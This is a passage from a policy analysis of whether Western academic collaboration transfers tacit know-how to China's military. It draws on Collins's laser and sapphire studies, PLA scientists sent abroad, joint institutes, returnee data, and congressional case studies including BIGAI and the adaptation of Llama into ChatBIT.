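Collins's best-known case is a gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had working in 1968 and kept secret until announcing it in 1970. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The device was neither large nor expensive, and anyone who had already made the simplest version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins interviewed had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved from a laboratory where people already knew how.

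In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that the written sources left out how short the wire from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor up beside the electrode, while those who had only the circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire kept the laser from firing.

Contact could also save needless work. One experienced laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossible. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one using aluminum banister rail.

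Collins did not claim that building the laser from written sources was impossible, and a later article with scale drawings and part numbers came closer to usable instructions. He also says that a British defense laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so a strong laboratory could do most of the development by itself. The British defense laboratory then gave the others most of their help, which suggests that one well-informed group can be enough for a whole country. If China already has such a group in a branch of AI, one more exchange student adds less.

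Contact does not guarantee that people share useful knowledge. British university laboratories saw one another as competitors, and some answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. A visiting professor may learn little from a wary host. It is harder to withhold knowledge from a doctoral student, because the student has to make the equipment work.

Collins's later study, of sapphire, shows that a few visits can be enough to pass on unwritten knowledge. A crystal's quality factor measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody elsewhere got much above 50 million. A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but the team still couldn't reproduce the high values. During the physicist's next visit,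 in June 1999, they passed 100 million, and one of the team soon repeated the measurement at Stanford without him.

The Glasgow physicists said the main thing they had learned was patience. They would have accepted a low reading after a morning, but the Russian would keep making tiny changes for days. Working with him had also convinced them that the Moscow result was real and so worth the effort. Early Russian work on sapphire was for gyroscopes in cruise missiles, so foreign scientists probably acquired skills that came partly from military work through about three weeks of academic visits.

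MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) took the idea furthest in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, later engineers would partly have to reinvent the bomb. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* sets out the evidence, which includes nearly fifty interviews with current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, as well as the history of Los Alamos, where the first American bombs were developed. The original 1942 staffing plan there was for 18 physicists and 20 assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because practical tasks that had looked simple turned out to be hard.

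The Soviet atomic bomb program is an imperfect test of how far documents can take a country without experienced people to teach it. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Soviet designers set out to copy it and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. But they also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing skill does not account for all of that time. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, so having experienced people was evidently not enough either. MacKenzie also concedes that some of the necessary skill can come from neighboring fields such as civilian nuclear power. A country with a large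 civilian AI industry has a similar resource.

### Whether AI is like this

Much AI research consists of software, which avoids one of the problems with the laser. A program has to contain every instruction the computer carries out, whereas a circuit diagram can leave out details such as the length of a wire.

Training a very large model is more like building the laser. A run can last for weeks on thousands of chips, and when it becomes unstable the engineers must decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy or change the data. A mistake in the data often makes the model somewhat worse without stopping the run. A team that has never trained a better model may not realize anything is wrong, much as the Glasgow physicists could have mistaken a low reading for a property of the crystal. Experience also helps researchers guess which small experiments will still work at a hundred times the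 size and which ideas to drop. People in the field call this research taste, and it seems hard to write down.

People who have the software may also still not know when to trust its results. American weapons designers in the 1990s used simulation programs of up to a million lines of code. They insisted to Mackenzie and Spinardi that human judgment was still needed, and estimated that the country had a few dozen fully experienced designers.

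However, much AI know-how now comes in a form that anyone can use. Collins observes that a difficult technique becomes routine once someone packages it so that users no longer need the skill behind it. An open-weight model, whose finished parameters anyone can download, is such a package. A PLA engineer can adapt one to sort satellite images without repeating the original training or meeting anyone who did it. AI agents can also read an error log, find the fault and test a repair, which used to require an experienced colleague. And the distillation that Reuters reported gave Chinese military researchers some of the abilities of American models without a human teacher.

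How much people still need to teach in person depends on the task. For many of the small, quick projects that dominate the PLA's published requests, a foreign mentor probably adds little now. Personal teaching probably matters more when software has to work with equipment. For example, reading the code won't show that a sonar classifier is failing because of how technicians mounted the microphones, or that a drone swarm is failing because its radios interfere with each other.

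Knowing how to train the largest models is probably valuable as well, but companies hold most of that knowledge. A doctoral student in an American engineering department would learn it mainly in an internship or a later job, so ending university partnerships would protect less of it than one might expect. The laser, sapphire and bomb cases are good reasons to look at people as well as papers, but they don't show how many months a visit saves in AI.

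### PLA scientists abroad

The most direct evidence about people concerns the PLA's own scientists. Joske estimated that the PLA sent more than 2,500 of them abroad. He started from a 2013 Chinese newspaper report that NUDT had sent 1,600 overseas "in recent years", and assumed that these trips began in 2007, when the PLA expanded the program. That is about 230 a year, which would bring NUDT's total to well over 2,000 by 2018 if the pace continued. NUDT accounted for about 80 percent of the papers that PLA scientists wrote with foreigners, so he assumed that it also accounted for 80 percent of the travelers and raised the total accordingly. He tried to exclude medical staff, and he checked the result against a second set of public data, which he did not identify for fear that someone would take it offline.

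The estimate is conservative. Multiplying 230 departures a year by eleven years and dividing by 0.8 gives almost 3,200. If the 1,600 had left over ten years instead of seven, the same method would still give about 2,200.

The starting figure is less certain. Joske also cites an August 2013 article in the PLA's newspaper. According to its headline, NUDT had sent just over 600 people abroad for further study in recent years, and all of them had returned on time. The two figures may be compatible, because the headline may leave out short visits. Joske found that only about half of the PLA's travelers were doctoral students, and that the others went for a year at most. But if the headline leaves out short visits, its claim that everyone returned covers only the 600 or so people it counted. The PLA also had a strong reason to advertise its students' loyalty.

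It is still very plausible that a high proportion of those sent abroad returned. NUDT seems to have sponsored only Communist Party members, and applicants had to show that they intended to come back and serve the military. Students from one of its colleges had regular video calls with its leaders while abroad. Joske also describes party branches abroad and rules that let the college call students home partway through their studies for "remedial education".

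He estimates that about 500 of the scientists went to the United States, 500 to Britain, and 300 each to Australia and Canada. These numbers are rough because he derived them from each country's share of the joint papers. Among the fields he names, autonomous vehicles are close to what the PLA wants from AI, and signal processing is the basis of radar and sonar recognition. Quantum physics and cryptography are less closely related. But he doesn't say how many scientists worked in each field, and some of the visiting scholars came from PLA institutes for aerodynamics, chemical defense and nuclear technology. A magazine run by China's education ministry predicted that training NUDT students at Cambridge would greatly improve defense communications, navigation and resistance to jamming, which is evidence of what the sponsors expected to gain.

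These scientists are the critics' strongest evidence. They worked for the PLA before they left, most of them very probably went back, and about half stayed abroad long enough to learn how a laboratory works. But nobody has published how many of them then worked on military AI, or how much of the knowledge they used in that work came from abroad. The estimate also ends in 2018, and in 2020 an American order barred graduate students and researchers with ties to military-civil fusion from entering the country, so the old annual rate is a poor guide to the present.

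### Recruits and doctoral students

The civilian defense universities supply the arms industry with people on a much larger scale. In *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*, a study of 2019 graduates from 45 elite Chinese universities, Fedasiuk and Weinstein (2020) found that state-owned defense companies hired about 6,000 graduates directly from 29 of the universities. That is more than twice as many people in one year as the PLA sent abroad in a decade, by Joske's estimate. Three-quarters of the recruits, or roughly 4,500, came from the Seven Sons. The companies hired far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees.

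This is good evidence that most Chinese defense engineers train in China. The count covers people whom companies recruited straight from Chinese universities. A Beihang graduate who left for a doctorate in California would normally be recorded as continuing her studies, and the 2019 figures would miss her if a missile company hired her five years later. The 6,000 could include doctoral students who had spent a year abroad as visitors, but CSET's headline figures do not separate them from the rest. The figures also combine every kind of job, so engine designers are counted together with programmers.

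Public job advertisements reveal little about military AI. CSET's *Assessing China's AI Workforce* found 79 AI openings at nine defense-affiliated universities and two posted by the PLA itself, compared with 2,877 postings related to surveillance. The armed forces can assign their own graduates and recruit privately, so the military counts are small mainly because outsiders can see little of this hiring.

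CSET also found training that did not require students to go abroad. In 2018 and 2019, 13 American technology companies, including Google, Intel and Microsoft, set up programs with the Seven Sons. Most of the programs trained faculty or developed courses in subjects such as machine learning, big data and chip design. They concern AI more directly than the hiring figures do, and teachers can pass on what they learn to every later class. But much introductory material on machine learning was already public, and because companies provided the help, it is more relevant to the debate over corporate ties than to the one over academic research.

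The House Select Committee on the CCP asked six American universities where their Chinese students had studied before. All six had students from leading Chinese defense universities, and Beihang graduates were at every one. At one university, federal grants or contracts paid for 402 of 1,139 Chinese graduate staff appointments. Of the federally funded appointments, 205 were in the college of engineering and 107 in the college of science.

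The committee describes all 402 as doing "sensitive research". But the number includes Chinese citizens of every background, most of whom may never have attended a defense university, and it does not show what they worked on, which universities may not know either. The University of Maryland told the committee that it does not comprehensively track the kind of research its students do, so it might be unable to say whether a Beihang graduate was working on robot vision or batteries.

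The committee says that students who go home "often" use what they learned to develop technologies that end up being used against the United States, but it gives no count of those who did. Its historical example is better evidence. In the 1950s, China sent tens of thousands of students, scientists and technicians to the Soviet Union, and many of those who returned became central to the program that built China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. This shows that foreign training can help build a military. But the Soviet Union was an ally that deliberately taught Chinese scientists in its defense laboratories, and China had few experts of its own at the time. A student earning a computer science doctorate at Purdue in 2025 is not being taught in an ally's defense laboratories, and China now has many more experts of its own.

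To carry useful skill from a Western laboratory into Chinese military AI, a person has to learn it abroad, return to China, take a job in military AI and use the skill there. Joske's figures cover the first two steps for PLA employees, but they include every subject, not just AI. CSET counts people with defense employers but does not establish which of them trained abroad. The House committee counts students in America, most of whom have not yet taken a permanent job. Multiplying the percentages from these studies would not give the share of people who complete all four steps, because those who return may be quite unlike those who stay. Some will have a defense job waiting for them, and others will go home because they could not get a visa.

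### Joint institutes

Joint institutes teach students who may never leave China. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025) identifies 21 joint ventures, out of thousands, as the highest-risk. The committee and the House education committee opened inquiries into nine, and eight have since closed or begun closing, including ventures by Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Michigan. The ninth, Duke Kunshan University, teaches data science and AI, and many of its students spend time at Duke's American campus. The select committee also found nearly 150 other partnerships with Chinese institutions linked to the defense industry. Three of these are joint degree programs that Arizona, Bryant and Utah State have with the Seven Sons.

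Chinese governments have often paid most of the cost of these institutes. Georgia Tech's institute in Shenzhen received more than $8.5 million in startup money, of which Georgia Tech contributed $28,000. The funding shows that Chinese officials valued the venture, though a city may want an American engineering school for its own technology companies as much as for the armed forces. The committee also prints photographs of Duke Kunshan students in military drills and calls the institutes PLA training grounds. First-year students across China do such drills, so the photographs are not evidence of special military work.

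The kind of teaching matters more. The University of Houston's institute with Dalian Maritime University enrolls 1,200 students in undergraduate mechanical, civil and electrical engineering. Such courses can improve the general supply of engineers, including those defense companies hire. But they mostly teach what is in textbooks, and a large lecture course is a poor way to pass on the judgment Collins described. The risk is closer to that of a doctorate when visiting American professors run laboratories at an institute, or when its students join research groups in the United States. The committee shows that some institutes offer this access, but it does not track whether their graduates go on to work in military AI.

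### Who stays and who returns

Foreign training can also take people away from China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, returned to a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these researchers, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Those still at American institutions included 41 who worked for companies and 40 who were professors.

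The United States gained far more of these researchers than it sent back. Some of the 87 might otherwise have strengthened Chinese laboratories, including ones that work for the PLA. Keeping all 100 out would have denied China what the ten who returned had learned in America, but it would also have left many of the others in China.

The sample starts with people who were still in the United States in 2019, so it omits anyone who finished a doctorate in 2015 and went straight home, and probably understates returns. It also covers only people who published at one very selective conference. Sheehan and Zhuang did not look for military ties, and their 100 researchers are a very different group from the students whom NUDT sponsored, nearly all of whom seem to have gone back. The return rate for students from the Seven Sons who pay for their own American doctorates is probably somewhere between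 those of the two groups, but neither study measures it.

The ten returnees were influential for such a small group. Five became professors at leading Chinese universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded startups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download, and many American startups build on them. Yang's return helped China's civilian AI industry a great deal. It may also have helped the PLA, but only because the PLA can download the models too. Moonshot is not known to have worked for the armed forces.

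Fewer talented researchers now seem to leave China. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Researchers who stay learn less from foreign supervisors, but China also loses fewer researchers to other countries.

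## Cases traced from joint research to military use

A few individual cases provide some evidence about whether knowledge gained abroad ended up in Chinese weapons, which counts of students and returnees cannot show. Congressional investigators present several of these cases as showing the whole path from an American laboratory to the PLA. The most complete cases concern stealth materials and hypersonic flight. In the AI cases, the research has usually been traced only as far as a Chinese scientist or institute with military ties.

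### Metamaterials

A metamaterial has a fine repeating pattern, often of copper, that bends radio waves in ways ordinary materials cannot. In 2006 a Duke University laboratory with Air Force funding used one to build a prototype "invisibility cloak" that steered microwaves around an object. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student on the project, suggested working with a laboratory in China, and Duke faculty agreed. In 2009 he and Chinese colleagues published a paper on a new version of the cloak that worked over a wider range of frequencies and was quicker to make.

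The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party writes that Liu also allegedly sent proprietary research to China without Duke's knowledge. Duke lost patent and licensing income, and others published some of its findings first. In 2018 Chinese state media reported the mass production of metamaterials for stealth. The committee thinks China's J-20 stealth fighter probably uses them, and adds that the military reportedly controls the production line.

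Duke approved the joint research but not the alleged transfer, so the case involves both collaboration and possible theft under cover of it. Liu, who later founded the technology company Kuang-Chi in Shenzhen, has denied wrongdoing, and American prosecutors never charged him.

The evidence is weakest on the connection between the cloak and the aircraft. A cloak guides waves around an object, while a stealth coating mostly absorbs them or scatters them away from the radar. The same design skills help with both, but the committee does not compare the Chinese product with Duke's designs. Nine years also passed between the joint paper and the report of mass production, long enough for Chinese engineers to have done a great deal themselves. Even so, no other case has both a named person alleged to have transferred unpublished work and a Chinese report of a military product.

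### Hypersonic flight

At several times the speed of sound, the air flowing past a vehicle can make a thin panel in its skin vibrate until the panel cracks. Heat makes this worse because it weakens the panel and can buckle it. Aeroelasticity is the study of such effects, and one of its leading American specialists is a Duke professor who has served on the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board and done research funded by the Army, the Air Force and NASA.

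Around 2019 he also began running a joint laboratory with Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons. The university named him as co-director in 2023, and papers credited the laboratory as late as January 2025. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party identifies two Chinese professors who had trained with him: Dan Xie, who studied under him from 2009 to 2015, and Aiming Shi, who was a visiting scholar at Duke in 2013. Both now teach at Northwestern Polytechnical and list defense projects with part of the title replaced by "XXX", a common way to hide sensitive details in Chinese publications.

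Xie's case is better evidence than Shi's that the training contributed to defense work. Six years is long enough to learn an expert's methods, and Xie's later projects include two very close to the Duke professor's subjects: the vibration of panels in supersonic airflow, and the combined effects of force and heat on hypersonic aircraft. Xie's defense work therefore very probably drew on the training. Shi already had a university post and a place in a defense laboratory before going to Duke, and one project on Shi's list dates from 2006. The list also includes work for the maker of China's commercial airliners.

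The committee does not identify a missile that uses anything from Duke or show that the professor shared results from his Air Force research. Textbooks cover much of the theory of panel vibration. The committee writes in the body of its report that American research "likely" advanced the PLA's strategic weapons, but it omits "likely" from the matching heading in the executive summary.

This is the strongest public case for the narrower claim that an American laboratory trained someone who then did Chinese military research in the same specialty. It is unknown how much sooner the PLA will have a better missile because of that training.

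### Nitrogen

The evidence is weaker in the nitrogen case, although the case sounds more alarming. A materials scientist at the Carnegie Institution in Washington spent years doing federally funded research into matter under extreme pressure. From 2011 to 2020 he also held a post at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Hefei, where he led a team that made metallic nitrogen. China selected him for its Thousand Talents program, which recruits scientists from abroad, and in 2015 gave him its highest award for foreign experts.

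Chinese news articles then linked the team's work to a powerful new explosive. According to the accounts that *CCP on the Quad* quotes, metallic nitrogen has ten times the energy of TNT and could lead to "fourth-generation nuclear weapons" that replace atomic bombs.

The physics does not support the comparison with atomic bombs. Nitrogen atoms in the air are bound tightly in pairs. Great pressure can force them into other arrangements that would release energy on returning to ordinary gas. This is chemical energy, like that of TNT. A kilogram of uranium that fissions completely releases as much energy as nearly 20 million kilograms of TNT, or about two million times what the articles claim for nitrogen. Metallic nitrogen might still make a very good explosive or rocket fuel if someone could produce it in quantity and keep it stable at normal pressure. But experimenters make it by squeezing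 a speck of nitrogen to more than a million times atmospheric pressure, and a warhead would need far more than a speck.

A team at a Chinese state laboratory clearly acquired the scientist's skill and used it. He also gave talks at a high-pressure research center that belongs to China's nuclear weapons complex and published with its scientists. The rest of the case depends on press articles whose writers had every reason to play up a national achievement. The House investigators have also become more careful. In 2024 they wrote that his collaboration had "critically advanced" China's nuclear weapons program, but a year later they wrote that it "allegedly" contributed.

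The Carnegie scientist's employer told the investigators that he had stopped working with Chinese institutions, and he said he stopped in about 2020. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found a paper he published with the high-pressure center in April 2024. Both accounts may be true, since papers can appear years after the work is done.

### Composites and the Academy of Engineering

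Another case involves an American professor who worked with Wuhan University of Technology for 12 years on light, strong composite materials and also did research for the Pentagon over more than a decade. The partners set up a joint laboratory, published together and trained students. The connection to weapons comes from a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body, rather than from American investigators or Chinese journalists as in the cases above. The document credits the professor with guiding China's work on new materials and manufacturing methods for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment".

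The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party treats this as an admission by China. It is better evidence than an author list, because a Chinese institution is claiming a defense benefit and attributing it to a foreign partner. But the passages the committee published read like a recommendation for an honor, and people who write those tend to play up the candidate's importance. The passages don't name a weapon or a manufacturer, or give a date when anything entered service.

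People have read too much into another passage. It describes how the US Navy and Boeing use such materials to make lighter structures, and says the technology matters for China's aerospace industry and defense. The Navy had funded some of the professor's research, and the committee draws attention to this overlap, but the passage does not state that the professor brought Navy technology to Wuhan. It also says that turbine blade coatings and materials' ability to withstand long periods of high heat remain a bottleneck for Chinese aircraft engines, so any help from the partnership had not solved those problems.

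### Scientists from Los Alamos

*The Los Alamos Club*, a 2022 study by Strider Technologies, identified at least 162 people who went to China between 1987 and 2021 after working at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and many of the others had been visitors or postdoctoral researchers. Strider connected returnees to Chinese work on hypersonics, warheads that penetrate deep underground, jet engines, quieter submarines and unmanned vehicles.

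One former postdoctoral researcher at Los Alamos applied for a Chinese patent on a penetrating warhead in 2007. The patent leaves little doubt about military intent, but it does not show that the PLA built the weapon or that the idea came from Los Alamos. The study is only loosely relevant to university partnerships because Los Alamos is a government weapons laboratory and the researchers changed employers. It shows that some foreign-trained scientists take up Chinese weapons research, but not what proportion of visiting students do so. The study also lists unmanned vehicles, but these need engines and airframes as well as software, so their inclusion does not establish a link to military AI.

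### The AI cases

Two of the six case studies in *CCP on the Quad* concern AI or robotics. One is about a scientist who taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, and directed a center there for computer vision and robot autonomy. He received at least $30 million in federal grants over three decades, and his Pentagon-funded work included robots for intelligence and surveillance. In 2020 he returned to China and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) with state support. BIGAI has recruited more than 30 scientists educated at leading American and British universities, many of them from his old center. Its researchers have since coauthored at least seven papers funded by the US Navy's research office or DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

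This is very good evidence that AI expertise built with American money moved to China. It moved as a working group whose members already knew how to do research together, which is the form of expertise hardest to get from papers. The evidence of military use is much weaker. He trained doctoral students at Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, and a company he had founded patented methods for recognizing pedestrians across cameras and detecting abnormal events. Those methods are at least as useful to police as to an army. He also compared BIGAI's mission to the program that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The comparison shows ambition, but it was also a good way to get officials' attention when he was urging the government to make general AI a national priority.

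The House investigators go further and write that the scientist was working with the Communist Party on "next generation military technologies" as early as 2004. As evidence, they cite an institute he founded near Wuhan that year, which in 2008 began a project under the 863 Program, a state plan for advanced technology. They describe the program as military, but it also funded a great deal of civilian science. UCLA told them that he had taken unpaid leave in November 2020, had received no outside research money through the university since then, and had retired in 2022.

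In the investigators' view, the US government paid for China's attempt to overtake the United States in AI. A sceptic would answer that a professor took a job in another country, which is common in academia, and that nobody has found a PLA system that uses his work. Both descriptions fit the evidence. They differ mainly on whether strengthening Chinese AI in general counts as strengthening the PLA. Under the definition of material aid, it does not count until it results in a military capability.

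The other case has a closer link to the armed forces. A specialist in control theory and neural networks at the University of Texas at Arlington received more than $12 million in federal money from 1982 on. He taught at least seven courses and workshops in China between 2015 and 2019. He also hosted a professor from Beihang for a year and wrote several papers with him on subjects including controlling drone swarms, coordinating underwater drones and maneuvering advanced aircraft. The Beihang professor was a deputy chief designer on major air force projects and supervised the development of a vehicle for near space, the thin air above normal flight altitudes.

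In this case, a designer of Chinese military aircraft spent a year with an American expert on a problem the PLA wants solved. He very likely learned something useful. But *CCP on the Quad* does not trace any method from their joint research to one of his aircraft, and given his experience, he may have brought as much knowledge to Texas as he took home.

The university told the investigators that it interviewed the Texas professor in 2019 and encouraged him to end his Chinese activities, and that he then left the talent program and stopped traveling to China. The investigators present three Pentagon grants as if all of them followed these measures, but the largest, $815,019 from the Navy for work on systems such as drone swarms, began in 2018. The Army did give him $750,000 afterward, in 2020. Its reviewers evidently did not think his past ties ruled him out, although they may have known less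 about the Beihang professor than the House investigators did.

### Underwater tracking, radar and drone networks

*CCP on the Quad* also lists Pentagon-funded papers with direct military uses, including one each on underwater tracking, fast radar targets and drone networks.

The underwater paper, published in 2016, deals with sonar that only listens. Such a sensor measures the direction of a sound but not the distance to its source, so each detection gives a line on a map. Two sensors give two lines, and the source is where they cross. With three submarines and a noisy sea, the lines cross in many places, and most crossings are false. The paper applies probabilistic multi-hypothesis tracking, which gives each detection a probability of belonging to each target and revises the probabilities as more detections arrive. A navy would want this method, which closely resembles what the PLA has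 requested for undersea use in its procurement documents.

The radar paper, from 2014, is about detecting faint targets that move very fast. A radar detects a faint target by adding up the echoes from many pulses, but a very fast target moves between pulses, so its echoes land in different places and do not add up. The method tries many possible speeds and adds the echoes along the path each speed would produce, until one makes the target stand out. This is signal processing more than AI, though the output could feed an AI system that identifies the target. The drone paper, from a 2021 conference, is about building a communications network in the air.

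*CCP on the Quad* gives each of these three papers one line and an endnote. It concludes that such research "has likely been used" to strengthen the PLA, but it does not trace any of the three to a laboratory, a supplier or a ship. The subjects are plainly relevant to the military, but it is not known whether a Chinese coauthor of any of the papers got anything beyond the published equations.

Graded by the four questions of material aid, the best AI-related cases look like this:

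| Case | Did something non-public pass? | Could the partner use it? | Did it reach a military system? | Would China have lacked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA and BIGAI | Almost certainly, through the people who moved | Yes | No system identified | Not examined |
| Texas and Beihang | Probably, during a year's visit | Yes, the visitor designs military aircraft | Plausible, not shown | Not examined |
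| Underwater tracking | Unknown | Probably | Not shown | Not examined |

### Laboratories with equipment in service

Cases can also be sought by starting with Chinese laboratories whose technology is known to be in military use. One at Changchun University of Science and Technology developed laser guidance equipment that the PLA has installed in its main battle tanks, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The same laboratory collaborated with Kansas State University on a 2023 paper that the US Navy helped fund. But the paper is about hexagonal boron nitride, a material for electronic and optical devices. The committee does not connect it to the tank equipment, and no other link is known.

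The evidence on radar and unmanned systems has similar gaps. A laboratory run by Shenzhen University, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the telecommunications company ZTE works on radar detection and intelligent unmanned systems, and says its results go into defense equipment. The US Navy or Air Force supported at least three of its joint papers between 2023 and 2025, but the committee does not describe their contents. Xidian University hosts the State Key Laboratory of Radar Signal Processing, and the university's *Key Research Areas* says its radar technology is in "critical radar systems across the country". The achievements listed with that claim are China's first weather radar, an early programmable signal processor and a searchlight radar. Xidian's AI achievements, including a "brain-like" imaging radar, are listed under a separate heading with no claim of deployment. *Key Research Areas* names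 no foreign partner for any of this work.

An AI case is most likely to be found in laboratories for automatic target recognition, radar signal processing, spaceflight control and unmanned aircraft. The CASI log of foreign contacts with defense laboratories is useful for finding out who met whom, but other records are needed to trace any later steps from a conference or visit to a weapon.

### Why the AI trail is thinner

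The strongest cases involve materials and high-speed flight. AI and autonomy account for only about 8 percent of the Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese coauthors, so AI should produce fewer cases even if each partnership carries the same risk. There are far too few cases to tell whether AI partnerships also help the PLA less often. The two House reports and the Duke metamaterials affair supply nine detailed cases, counting the nitrogen scientist once. In three of them (metamaterials, nitrogen and composites), a Chinese source credits the work with a military result. Two of the nine concern AI or robotics, and neither is among those three. If the three had been picked at random from the nine, there would still be a 42 percent chance that neither AI case would be among them.

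Another explanation is that software leaves fewer traces. A new material needs a factory, and researchers can trace the factory's owners and suppliers. For example, Stoff and colleagues showed that a welding laboratory at Harbin Institute of Technology is now jointly run with a naval shipyard and a subsidiary of China's main missile developer. The laboratory claims to have helped build aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, and it has 102 recent papers with American institutions. An algorithm can pass from a university to a contractor on a laptop, and it can't be seen in photographs of the finished drone.

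Invisibility can't explain everything, though, because some traces would survive in AI as well as they do in materials. Stoff and colleagues found a 2023 paper by a Stanford postdoctoral researcher and several Chinese defense institutions that openly credited the 173 Program, a fund set up by the Central Military Commission. AI researchers can name a military sponsor just as easily. University biographies list defense prizes for programmers as well as metallurgists, and the PLA's award notices already name suppliers of AI.

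The way investigators have searched probably explains much of why so few cases have been traced from joint research to military use. The House staff began with American grants and looked for Chinese coauthors with military ties. This method is good at finding suspicious partners, but investigators who use it tend to stop once they have found them. The staff examined only a small sample of the papers, and they did not start from a Chinese military AI system and work back to the people who built it.

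Still, the lack of a better AI case makes frequent, easily visible aid to military AI unlikely. The House investigators had Chinese-language researchers, access to university records and a strong interest in AI, yet they featured BIGAI, for which they could name no military system. If there were many obvious cases in open sources, the investigators would probably have found one. Their not finding one is much weaker evidence against aid that is rare or well hidden, such as a tracking method that a former visitor adapted for a contractor under a classified project.

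## Whether China could have obtained the knowledge anyway

Even if a joint project could be traced all the way to a PLA drone, the PLA might have had the same knowledge without the project. Critics of restrictions think that in AI it usually would have had much the same thing. China trains its own researchers, its universities write most of their papers without foreign coauthors, its companies give away strong models, and resellers offer American hardware. A Chinese group that loses a foreign coauthor can find another or do the work alone. The critics are largely right about general-purpose software, but their argument is much less certain for sensing and control, where a project may need private data, test equipment or an experienced supervisor.

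### Research and training at home

The Seven Sons do most of their published research without foreign partners. Murphy looked at their English-language papers in science and engineering from 2013 to 2022. Purely Chinese teams wrote 75.7 percent of those from Northwestern Polytechnical University and 89.7 percent of those from Harbin Institute of Technology, with the other five universities in between. More than 35,000 of Beihang's papers listed no other institution. When the seven universities worked with other Chinese institutions, they most often chose the Chinese Academy of Sciences or a university in the same city.

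Counting papers in Chinese would probably raise the domestic share. But a domestic paper may still owe something to foreign training, because the databases record only where an author works now. A Beihang professor who spent six years in an American laboratory counts as purely Chinese. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of Chinese papers in the most-cited 5 percent of journals in each field had an author with a present or earlier American affiliation. This suggests that current affiliations can leave out many foreign ties. It does not contradict Murphy's figure, because it covers all Chinese institutions and only the top journals.

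China's domestic research has also improved. According to Wagner, Chinese papers without foreign coauthors drew about 15 percent fewer citations than the world average for their fields in 2018 and reached the average around 2024 or 2025. Their share of China's output rose from 77 to 82 percent between 2018 and 2025. Wagner's totals imply that joint papers also increased, from roughly 140,000 to 230,000 a year, but more slowly. Citation counts may overstate the quality of Chinese work, since Murphy's colleagues in China told him that false data and citation trading were rampant.

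The number of joint papers between the Seven Sons and American institutions, by contrast, began to fall in 2019 after rising for six years. The decline was steepest at Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical. Murphy does not know the cause. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* also reports that American-Chinese collaboration in critical technologies peaked in 2019, although the United States remained China's largest research partner.

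Chinese computer scientists mostly kept their foreign partners after governments made such ties more troublesome. Wagner found that the share of China's papers with foreign coauthors fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science and several other technical fields, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. She infers that researchers keep the partnerships they value most. They may value them for citations and careers as much as for knowledge, so the pattern only hints that Chinese groups would find their partners' skills hard to replace.

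The best evidence on home-trained AI talent concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models for anyone to download. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, April 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five main papers. Only 24 percent had any tie to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there. An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions.

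A Chinese company can therefore build a very strong model with staff trained largely in China. But of the 31 people in the team's core, who appear on all seven papers, only ten had spent their whole recorded careers there. The 80 authors with an American affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. They may have been exceptional before they left China, and a few famous names could have raised the average, but DeepSeek might have worked more slowly or built worse models without them.

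The PLA has to compete with companies for people like these, but it can use the models they release.

### Models anyone can download

ChatBIT is the clearest case of the PLA's research system using foreign AI without a foreign partner. Six Chinese researchers described this military tool in a June 2024 paper, which Reuters reported on that November in an article carried by The Japan Times (2024). Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a fairly small language model that the American company Meta had released for download, and adapted it to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's terms for its later Llama 3 prohibit military applications, but RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that such terms are hard to enforce after release.

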